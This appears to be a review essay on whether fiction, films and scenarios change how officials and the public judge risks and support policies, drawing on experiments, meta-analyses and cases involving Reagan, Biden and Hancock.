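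Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar problem when experts considered how history might have gone differently. The more effort the experts put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

A warning about this mistake may help. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned people in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but also told them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 1. Over the following year, people who took it forecast real events more accurately than untrained people. The probability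 course, which taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, improved accuracy more. The gains were modest. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, people working alone averaged 0.44 in a question's first week with no training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training.

### How repetition feeds belief

Participants in most of these experiments judged a danger alone, whereas officials also hear other people talking about it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a self-reinforcing process they call an availability cascade, in which someone expresses a belief about a danger, others repeat it, and it comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

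People join a cascade for two reasons. Some have little information of their own and take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others want approval or fear criticism, so they repeat the belief in public whatever they privately think. A minister might order a review of a danger she does not believe in, because her colleagues and the newspapers seem to believe in it. This would count as policy uptake even though the story had not persuaded her. Cascades also make support for a belief look broader than it is. If 20 columnists warn of a danger because they have read one another, they add little to the evidence that the first one had.

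Kuran and Sunstein blame cascades for costly overreactions to three real events: the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, a scare over Alar (a chemical growers sprayed on apples), and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which many people at first took for a terrorist attack. They say a salient event generally sets off a cascade. A widely seen film might do the same, but their cases don't show it.

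Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades by drawing attention to particular problems "availability entrepreneurs". Unlike Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, these people need not have a solution ready. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy about neglected problems. But the campaigns can also spread serious mistakes, so Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants from mass pressure and give the public an accessible scientific database on risks.

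Security officials already have some insulation from cascades, since they often hold information that the public lacks, and people with plenty of their own information may resist a cascade. But a cascade can also be confined to a small group, such as a core of activists with a shared aim. Specialists who read the same scenarios and one another's comments on them could probably produce a cascade that few outsiders would notice.

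### The case for scenarios

Stories that raise people's estimates of a danger are a problem only if those estimates were about right beforehand. Estimates of unprecedented dangers may be far too low. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who in 1962 called people on flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience". The managers he studied seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people in a conflict credit their opponents with too little initiative, because their own plans come to mind more easily than their opponents' do. A novel that follows the enemy's planning might correct this.

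Suppose an official puts the chance of some attack at 0.1 per cent, and a film triples his estimate to 0.3 per cent. If the real chance is 1 per cent, his estimate is still too low but closer to the truth. If the real chance is 0.01 per cent, the film has made his estimate less accurate. He can't tell from the film which is the case, which is a good reason to want a mechanism that an expert can check.

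The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued that scenarios give planners "ersatz experience" of situations with no past parallel. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) cites this idea with approval, but also notes that many pandemic reports and war games failed to prepare the United States for COVID-19. Focusing on one vivid danger can also do harm, because every precaution creates hazards of its own. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) argues that cautious people often choose which risk to guard against by how easily it comes to mind, regardless of its actual size.

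Some benefits of scenarios do not depend on getting probabilities right. Peter Scoblic, who studies how organisations think about the future, said in Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020) that scenario work had led people in the US Coast Guard to think twenty years ahead and persuaded them that doing so was worthwhile.

Other researchers have tried combining imagined events with data. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which people judged pandemic risks better after an exercise that paired facts with imagined consequences. Despite his Canadian results, Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios, and *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting in national security. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock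 and Scoblic, 2021) explains that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility, while forecasters think they can calculate odds. In a combined approach, the blackout novel might suggest questions that forecasters could answer, such as whether any power company will report an intrusion in the coming year.

### From a judgement to a decision

In most of these experiments, the researchers recorded only an estimate. A higher estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the point at which acting seems worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $300 million. The expected loss is $420,000 at the Istanbul forecasters' lower figure of 0.14 per cent and $1.41 million at 0.47 per cent, so an official who compared the expected loss with the cost would reject the measure at the lower figure and adopt it at the higher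 one. If the measure cost $10 million, neither estimate would justify it. Few officials decide this way, and an official who finds a danger more likely may still think that it is another department's responsibility or that nothing can be done about it.

The homeowners who subscribed to cable television did act on what they had imagined. But they were spending their own money on something pleasant, and they didn't need an agency to agree or a legislature to vote.

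The Istanbul forecasters read a single sentence about Poland. A novel might affect judgement more, because readers absorbed in a story, a state called narrative transportation, tend to argue against it less. But officials also consult other people, and experiments on people judging alone can't show how much that matters. His general's answer may well have influenced Reagan more than anything he felt during the film.

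## Experiments on fiction and political attitudes

An official may come to think a danger is more likely without wanting the government to act on it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether stories change what people want as well as what they expect. Most of the people they tested were students, paid online participants or television viewers, so the results apply most directly to the public. The results may still bear on policy, because officials watch the same films as everyone else and elected officials care what voters think.

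### Absorption in a story

Absorption in a story, or narrative transportation, is a common explanation for why fiction persuades. Green and Brock (2000) describe it in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* as a merging of attention, mental imagery and feeling. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may also temporarily lose touch with facts that contradict the story.

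Green and Brock measure absorption in a story with 15 statements that people rate on a seven-point scale after reading, for a total between 15 and 105. The statements cover, for example, whether readers could picture the events, whether their minds wandered and whether the story affected them emotionally. Readers of a true story about the murder of a little girl in a shopping mall scored 74 on average. When Green and Brock rewrote the story so that the girl just giggles at a clown blowing bubbles, the average fell to 62.

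In their first experiment, 97 students read the murder story, in which the killer is a psychiatric patient. More absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common than less absorbed readers did. They were also more inclined to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (the usual standard for ruling out chance). The story came from a medical book about how people die, and its author was not arguing for any policy on psychiatric patients, but readers seem to have drawn a policy lesson anyway. An official could do the same with a thriller, which is one way misdirected uptake might begin.

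Green and Brock start from the theory that people believe what they read by default and must make an effort to disbelieve it. Someone caught up in a plot is reluctant to stop and make that effort, so objections never form. They also suggest that a story may feel like the reader's own experience, and that readers who grow fond of a character may give more weight to what that character believes.

The evidence that absorbed readers argue less with a story is fairly indirect. Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts, a standard way of counting objections, but the students wrote things like "Horrifying", which the researchers could not classify as agreement or disagreement. In a second experiment, more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. That fits the theory, but noticing false notes could also have stopped people from becoming absorbed. A later experiment with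 258 people gives more convincing evidence about the effect of absorption itself. Reading instructions made some people less absorbed, and their beliefs ended up less in line with the story.

Another possibility is that readers become absorbed in stories that confirm their opinions. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

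They also told some readers that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction. The label made almost no difference to absorption or beliefs. About a third of the readers could not correctly say afterwards which kind of text they had read, but the results were much the same among those who could. An official who knows that a film is invented may therefore still be influenced by it.

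These findings do not guarantee that a given story will affect a given audience. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) found that identical material had different effects in different samples, and they warned against generalising about absorption and counter-arguing, even though both seem well established.

### How large the effects are

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of these, researchers compared people who received a story with people who received no message or an unrelated one. On average, the story moved its audience towards its message by 0.24 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the middle to a point above 59 per cent of people.

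Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour each shifted by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Stories designed to teach or persuade did no better than those made mainly to entertain. Braddock and Dillard's earlier review, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (2016), also found positive effects on all four outcomes.

The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Laboratory participants have agreed to sit and watch, and then answer questions about the subject. An official who sees a film at the weekend is in a situation closer to that of the field experiments, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

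Very little of this research concerns security. Of the 63 experiments, 28 dealt with health and 22 with prejudice against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Only four measured how important people thought an issue was. The average effect on importance was 0.16, but plausible values ranged from −0.13 to 0.46. The experiments provide much better evidence that stories change opinions about an issue than that they raise its priority. They leave open whether fiction puts issues on the agenda, as people often say it does.

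### Whether the effects last or grow

Some researchers think that a story's influence grows after people finish it. They base this on the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget why they distrusted it. Fiction could work this way if readers remember a claim but forget it came from a novel.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Appel and Richter tested whether false claims in a story change readers' beliefs. Their experiment involved 81 people in Germany. Fifty-eight read a story about a staged kidnapping, in which the characters made true and false claims about everyday matters, such as whether exercise strengthens or weakens the heart. The other 23 read an unrelated story. On a nine-point scale, the false claims shifted beliefs by 0.34 points among people questioned straight away and by 0.61 points among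 those questioned two weeks later.

The two groups of 29 were separate, so the experiment did not follow anyone's beliefs as they grew stronger. Also, few people would have had any reason to discuss the claims in the meantime, whereas an official who picks up a mistaken idea about computer security from a film will probably hear it challenged within days.

Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), reviewed the wider research and found that the effect requires a message that makes a strong impression at first. The increase in persuasion is larger when people learn of a reason to distrust the message only after receiving it. A minister who is shaken by a film and hears the next morning that the plot is nonsense would fit these conditions better than one who knew all along that she was watching fiction.

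Most of the evidence suggests that a story's effects persist but weaken. Rahmani and colleagues put the average effect at 0.27 standard deviations immediately after a story and 0.20 after a delay of more than a day. The difference could be due to chance, and different experiments contributed to the two figures. But effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them in both the short and long term, though some were still present more than a year later.

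Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, looked at 14 studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages, such as brochures. Stories had a persuasive advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at follow-ups an average of 62 days later. The advantage lasted, but there was no good evidence that it grew. All but two of the studies were about health.

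On this evidence, any effect of *WarGames* on Reagan's views had probably faded by the time he signed his computer security directive fifteen months later. If the film contributed to the directive, it more likely did so through the question he asked his general.

### Stories compared with reports

An audience that changes its mind after a film might have done the same after reading a report with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experiments that compared the two formats directly. Stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Oschatz and Marker's results favour stories a little more clearly, but the advantage for fictional stories at later follow-ups was only 0.08 and may have been zero.

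Xu (2022) combined 65 comparisons between narrative and statistical evidence, involving 13,113 people, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* reports that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. This fits *WarGames*, which prompted the president to ask about a weakness that Willis Ware had been pointing out for years. If they are right, fiction mainly helps a warning reach a member of the elite, and a good briefing might be just as persuasive if the same person read it.

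### Dystopian fiction and political violence

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested whether stories about oppressive governments change people's views on rebellion. They ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and about 700 students. In the first, some participants read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two series set in harsh future societies, and watched scenes from the film version. Others saw neither. All participants rated how justified various actions are when people perceive a government as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

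In their appendix, Jones and Paris pool the answers of 550 people from the three experiments who saw either *The Hunger Games* material or nothing.

| Action against an unjust government | Average rating, no story | Average rating, *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

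The second experiment tested whether violent images alone could explain the result. One group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which feature no oppressive government, and did not become significantly more accepting of political violence. In the third experiment, one group read and watched real news about the anti-government protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, including footage of injured protesters and riot police. The news had little effect. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest at 30 on average, compared with 23 for the news group.

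The claim that fiction can influence attitudes more than real events is less well supported than the pooled result. In the third experiment taken alone, the *Hunger Games* group was only about five points more accepting of violent protest and armed rebellion than people who saw nothing, and neither difference was statistically significant. The real protests were also in a distant country, and news of injustice closer to home might have affected American students more.

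Even after the rise from 20 to 27, most people were far from endorsing armed rebellion. The story did not significantly change how likely participants thought they were to sign a petition, contact their representative or volunteer. It also did not reduce their trust in politicians, although many people expect dark fiction to make audiences cynical. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Jones and Paris wrote that such fiction was highly unlikely to send people into the streets by itself. Participants became more willing to excuse an action in principle, but nobody asked them about a policy.

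### Films about killer robots

Charli Carpenter, who had observed the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and Kevin Young ran an experiment on that specific policy, which they described in Good Authority. Opponents of the campaign said it was using science fiction to scare the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and television series they had seen, some of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their opinions on the weapons. The researchers also varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots".

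Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

Young and Carpenter concluded that killer-robot fiction influences devoted fans and has no measurable effect on everyone else. The influence on fans is uncertain because people choose how much science fiction they watch, and those who watch a lot may differ in other ways that affect their views on weapons. The experiment also doesn't establish that fiction has no effect on everyone else, because it only reminded participants of *The Terminator*, which is a much weaker experience than watching the film. The results do suggest that campaigners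 gain little with the general public by alluding to a famous film. An AI takeover scenario might have a similar problem if it most affects people who already read such scenarios.

### The audience of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The film aired at a tense time in the Cold War, and many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race. Because ABC had set the date in advance, researchers could question people before and after they saw it.

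*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* aired, some before the film and some after. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) describes a study in which households answered questions two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards.

Most before-and-after studies of the film found no increase in viewers' hostility to nuclear weapons. Schofield and Pavelchak thought that press reports of opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact. They also examined how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. Either could change without changing which weapons or treaties people wanted.

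Policy views stayed much the same, perhaps partly because few viewers needed a film to learn that nuclear war would be terrible. The film also left open how to avoid one, so viewers who favoured disarmament could take it as proof that the weapons had to go, while those who favoured deterrence could take it as proof that the country needed enough of them to prevent an attack. Both might have become more frightened without changing their opinions.

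The surveys also had weaknesses. People were not randomly assigned to watch the film, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed from the start. Non-viewers were also a poor comparison group because the publicity reached them too. Telephone calls on the same evening recorded first reactions, before people had talked to anyone about the film. Still, given the size of its audience, *The Day After* is hard to reconcile with the view that warning films work by changing public opinion on policy. Reagan also watched it, and the surveys don't rule out an effect on him.

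### Making a distant risk feel close

A more recent pair of experiments measured worry and policy views separately. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to write an opening and to work out how that future would affect them. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes, while the system offers short, optional suggestions.

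In the first experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read an ordinary story written by experts, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The expert story in the first experiment was about a girl cured of cancer. The one in the second was about a satellite attack and came from a NATO workshop.

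The researchers then measured how close the risk felt to participants' own lives and whether they supported policies such as more spending. The figures below are the effects of the personalised stories, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
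| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they substantially affected policy views only for satellites. In that case, participants gave higher priority to cybersecurity spending and were more willing to vote against a candidate who cut it.

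Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the expert-written stories' effect without personalisation. For satellites, the NATO scenario made the risk feel closer by about 0.5 standard deviations (0.90 − 0.38) but moved policy attitudes by only about 0.1 (0.67 − 0.54). For science funding, the story about the girl made the issue feel closer by about 0.4 but did not move attitudes. Most warning fiction resembles these stories more than the personalised ones, because all its readers get the same text.

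Ashkinaze and colleagues think the personalised stories changed more minds about satellites because people had less settled views on them. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's opinions about it. Among participants who said they knew little about science funding, the stories increased support for it by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, while the effect among the rest was close to zero. The researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It would also fit *The Day After*, since by 1983 Americans had been arguing about nuclear weapons for decades.

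In the science experiment, about 13 per cent of the participants who described what had not worked said, in one way or another, that they had become so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. One had thought more about science funding in their own life than about science funding overall. In the satellite experiment, about 17 per cent of the critical comments were complaints that the story showed the disruption but gave no concrete mechanism by which an attack had caused it and no actionable policy for preventing it. Each complaint came from a minority of the participants who had criticisms, so these figures do not show that either problem was common.

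Precise details helped some people and put off others. The 14-month wait was among both the most often praised and the most often criticised features. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible; one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Every date or number in a forecast-style scenario carries the same risk, because it gives sceptical readers something definite to reject. Even so, complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where the effect on policy views was larger.

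The researchers measured everything immediately after the writing, and the participants knew what the subject was. The effects would probably be smaller a month later. A general increase in support for satellite security also leaves open which measure to adopt, who should pay for it and what to cut instead. People who agree that a danger is serious often disagree about these questions.

Officials who work on a subject know more about it than almost any of these participants did. If familiarity weakens a story's effect on policy views, stories should have the most influence when an official is new to a subject or the subject is new to everyone. However, scenarios did sway the specialists in Tetlock's exercises, who were estimating probabilities rather than choosing policies. Both results could be right, because an expert might come away from a scenario more convinced that the danger is real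 and still want the same policy.

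## Evidence on how officials respond to fiction

Officials are hard to recruit, so researchers have run far fewer experiments on them than on students. These experiments mostly use short messages and survey questions, not novels or films. Other evidence comes from a historian's work on Ronald Reagan, an unusually keen reader of fiction, and from what officials and their aides have told journalists.

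### Whether officials respond like the public

In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered experiments run on both the public and an elite group, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. He compared how 162 treatments (information or wording that only some participants received) affected the two groups. The effects differed significantly for 39 treatments. After he corrected for the differences that chance would produce in so many comparisons, 19 remained, or 12 per cent of all the treatments.

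Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up under many checks but doubted how much it proves. They removed 23 treatments that were placebos or had little to do with politics. Of the remaining 139, only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elite groups. A treatment that affects neither group makes officials and the public look alike, even if they think differently. The elite group responded differently from the public to 12 (43 per cent) of the 28 treatments that affected the public.

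That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Treatments were more likely to be among the 28 if chance had inflated their effect on the public, and chance would not have inflated their effect on officials in the same way. The true rate of disagreement may be between 12 and 43 per cent, so experiments on the public are a rough guide to how officials respond but can't safely replace testing officials.

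Holding office does not seem to protect people from common errors of judgement. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than non-politicians to persist with a course of action on which they had already spent resources, and to keep whatever policy the task presented as the status quo. This preference for the status quo is a problem for writers of warning fiction, because an official can believe a warning and still prefer the existing policy.

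The evidence on the conjunction fallacy is mixed. In an experiment with 211 Dutch local councillors, those asked about an earthquake in the province of Groningen rated it more likely, on average, than others rated a natural disaster of any kind in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. The difference was barely significant. A question closer to the plot of a thriller did not produce the error. Councillors correctly thought their town was more likely to make the headlines for any reason than because of a terrorist attack on a public holiday. Students answered the same way, so the question may have been a poor test.

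Party interest also matters to officials. Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, asking about changes to political rules, such as redrawing electoral districts for partisan advantage. Half the participants learned that the change would help their own side. According to his summary in Cambridge University Press' *Celebrating our 2000th Element*, this information raised support by about 15 percentage points, with similar effects among officials and the public. A scenario may therefore do well because its remedy suits the governing party, regardless of the story's quality.

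### Stories and statistics sent to legislators

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on childcare policy with American state legislators. In late 2019 the researchers invited 7,387 legislators to take part, and they analysed the answers of 623. Some read a story about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two young children. Others read a plain argument for the same policies, a combination of the two, or nothing. Stories could fail to raise support and could even lower it, contrary to what the researchers expected. Some of the same researchers had found that a similar story increased support among the general public.

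They point out that legislators, unlike most of the public, have to think about how a programme would work for a whole population, what it would displace and what political reaction it would get. Legislators also hear stories like Alisha and Jason's from lobbyists all the time, and may have learned to resist them.

*How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support* (Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach, 2015) reports an earlier experiment that illustrates this resistance. It asked 496 state legislators to read about food deserts, poor areas without a supermarket nearby. A story about one person, Jason, produced more objections than a story about a whole community. One legislator wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." Adding a map of food deserts across the United States offset this disadvantage, presumably by showing that Jason's case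 was typical. Adding the map to the community story made no difference.

Nobody can draw such a map for an event that has never happened. For fiction that warns of such an event, the nearest equivalent may be an expert who has checked how the event would unfold and can tell an official which steps in the story are realistic.

Some trials have found no advantage for either format. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, randomly gave 331 elected local officials one of four briefs about zoning and obesity: a conventional summary, a story, a version that presented risks in simple terms, or a mixture of the last two. No version did significantly better than the others, and 42 per cent of the officials said they were likely to use their brief. The officials' existing priorities mattered more, as those who valued data about their own area when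 choosing issues had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. However, 92 per cent of participants valued such data, so the comparison group was small and the true figure could be from about 2 to 50.

Staff may be more receptive to stories than the legislators they work for. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which staff preferred to use and share story-based briefs, while legislators were more likely to use and share statistical ones. A novel might therefore reach a minister through an enthusiastic adviser. Responses to statistics can also differ by party. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* reports a 2021 trial in which such evidence had different effects on Democratic and Republican state legislators' engagement with material on behavioural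 health.

All of these trials concerned domestic policy, and the few officials who volunteered may have been unusually interested in research. They also knew they were reading about policy. A president watching a film at the weekend does not expect anyone to lobby him, so he may be less guarded than a legislator reading a policy brief.

### Fiction as a kind of experience

Officials often have to make decisions about situations they have never faced. Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, argue that fiction can partly make up for this lack of experience. On their account, people build a mental picture from a story of how events unfold, what a place is like or what a strategy leads to, without separating the story's facts from its inventions. The picture later affects their judgement in much the same way as a memory or something learned from a textbook, and it can even displace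 accurate information. After reading a novel about a major war, a president who has never fought one may feel that he knows roughly how it would go.

This would explain why it makes so little difference whether readers think a story is true. It also implies that fiction should influence officials most when they have no real experience to compare it with, as is the case for most of the subjects of warning fiction, including a war between nuclear powers and a takeover by AI.

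Officials use history in a similar way. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who studied how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam, identified six uses of analogies: defining the situation, indicating what is at stake, suggesting a policy, predicting its chances of success, judging whether it is morally right, and warning of the dangers of the alternatives. Slaughter (2020), in *The Wrath of Khong*, applied this list to early and mid-twentieth-century science fiction and early American military space policy. She looked at the themes of space as a frontier, nuclear apocalypse and human spaceflight. All three helped policymakers define the situation, find policies and judge what was right, and two also warned against alternatives. None helped them assess the stakes or predict whether a policy would succeed.

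A historical case has a real outcome, whereas a novelist can make any policy succeed or fail. Fiction may therefore be a good source of policy ideas but not of evidence about whether they would work. However, Slaughter studied the themes of a whole genre, so her findings provide little evidence of how any one book affected any one official.

### Reagan as a reader of fiction

Griffin's dissertation, *The Good Guys Win* (2018), is the most detailed attempt to find synthetic experience in a real president, Ronald Reagan. It draws on interviews with former officials, including Colin Powell, and with science fiction writers. Griffin argues that westerns, science fiction and thrillers helped Reagan put information in context and imagine the near future. He thinks fiction also gave Reagan empathy for people living under communist rule, which helped him distinguish them from their governments.

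Griffin sees harm as well as benefit in this. He argues that Reagan read narrowly and that his reading reinforced stereotypes about the developing world. In Griffin's view, the resulting policies failed and badly hurt many people in Latin America, the Middle East and South Africa. Officials can apply what they absorb from fiction to places and problems its author never had in mind.

The most specific example is *Red Storm Rising*, Tom Clancy's novel about a conventional war in Europe, which Reagan read before meeting the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986. Daniel and Musgrave, in an article excerpted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy*, cite Griffin's view that the book helped persuade Reagan that the United States could do without nuclear weapons. Reagan also recommended it to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, as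 "an excellent picture of the Soviet Union's intentions and strategy". That recommendation is better evidence than a reference in a speech, because he was not trying to win over voters.

But Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons when the novel came out. He had called for making them obsolete in a televised speech three years earlier, in 1983, so the novel at most made that goal seem safer.

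Reagan's love of stories makes his case harder to interpret. Griffin quotes Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who thought Reagan used stories to convey a larger message. If so, many of his references to films and novels show how he persuaded others rather than what persuaded him. David Stockman, Reagan's first budget director, described cabinet members taking advantage of the president's confusion and using films and comic strips to win him over. In such a case, the adviser who chose the film would largely deserve the credit or blame.

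Historians also disagree about whether Reagan had a strategy that fiction could have shaped. James Graham Wilson argues that the leaders improvised and that no master plan explains the end of the Cold War, while Melvyn Leffler considers Gorbachev's actions more decisive than Reagan's. Griffin could be right about Reagan's imagination even if it had little effect on events.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

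On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government and directed agencies to write standards and guidance. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

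Reed did not claim that the film produced the executive order, though people sometimes retell the story that way. Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI in June, before the film reached cinemas in July. His science advisers and his cabinet each discussed the subject at two meetings before the order. Boak and O'Brien connect his interest in labelling AI-generated content to fake images and sounds, and Reed recalled that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had heard about voice cloning. Boak and O'Brien do not credit the film with any of the order's measures.

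The film may have added to Biden's sense of urgency, but there is no sign that the order would have been different or later without it. Reed was also talking to reporters while the White House was publicising the order, and a story about the president and a Tom Cruise film was useful for that publicity.

### Hancock and *Contagion*

Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, told LBC Radio in February 2021 that he had learned from *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, that the greatest stress comes once a vaccine has been developed and people argue over who should get it first. According to the BBC's *Covid*, he said he had therefore insisted on ordering two doses for every adult and had asked early for clinical advice on priorities, which the government published in August or September 2020. He added that the film was not his "primary" source of advice.

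This account connects a particular part of the plot to two measures over which Hancock had authority. ITV's *Covid* (2021) reports that he ordered 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine against his advisers' preference for 30 million, so his personal view apparently mattered. A former adviser in his department also gave the account some support, telling Sky News that Hancock "would keep referring to the end of the film".

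The size of the order is weaker evidence of the film's influence than it looks. At two doses each, 30 million doses would cover 15 million people and 100 million would cover 50 million, close to the number of adults in Britain. Anyone who had decided to protect every adult could have calculated the larger figure. The early priority list fits the plot more closely, but an experienced public health official could also have foreseen the argument over priority. *Contagion* had an epidemiologist, Ian Lipkin, as its scientific adviser, so Hancock may have learned from the film what specialists already knew.

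*Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble* (Bush, 2021) gives another reason for caution, which is that Hancock may have cited the film because it was politically safe. Through most of 2020 he was one of a handful of ministers who expected science to provide a way out of the pandemic, and some colleagues thought him absurdly optimistic. By 2021 he could not remind people of this without embarrassing the prime minister, but he could mention a popular film without offending anyone. The New European reported that when the remark attracted ridicule, he played down the film's role and told *Good Morning Britain* that he had consulted numerous sources.

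Hancock probably thought about *Contagion* while making these decisions. The film may have strengthened his resolve or helped him explain himself quickly to sceptical advisers. It is much less certain that he would have settled for 30 million doses without it.

### Telling influence from a good anecdote

An official's remark about a film is stronger evidence of the film's influence if the official made it before the decision, in private, to someone he was trying to convince. Reagan's recommendation to Thatcher comes closest to meeting these conditions. Hancock's interview came months after the orders, but minutes or messages from 2020 in which he cited the film when arguing with his advisers would make his account much stronger.

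Evidence that an official changed his mind after watching a film would be better still. If records showed that Hancock accepted 30 million doses one week, watched the film, and demanded 100 million the next, with no new scientific advice in between, it would be hard to deny that the film influenced him. For Biden, the equivalent would be a provision that was missing from drafts before the Camp David weekend and that he asked for afterwards.

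### What makes an official receptive

In all of these cases, the official was concerned about the issue before encountering the story. Reagan wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, Biden was holding meetings about AI, and Hancock believed in vaccines. Prior concern makes an official more likely to take a story seriously, but it also leaves less for the story to change. A story probably makes the most difference to an official who is uneasy about a danger but has not yet decided what to do.

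What an official can do next depends on their authority over the matter. Biden could sign an order without waiting for Congress, and Hancock could insist on a larger contract. A state legislator who finds a story just as convincing has one vote and has to persuade colleagues.

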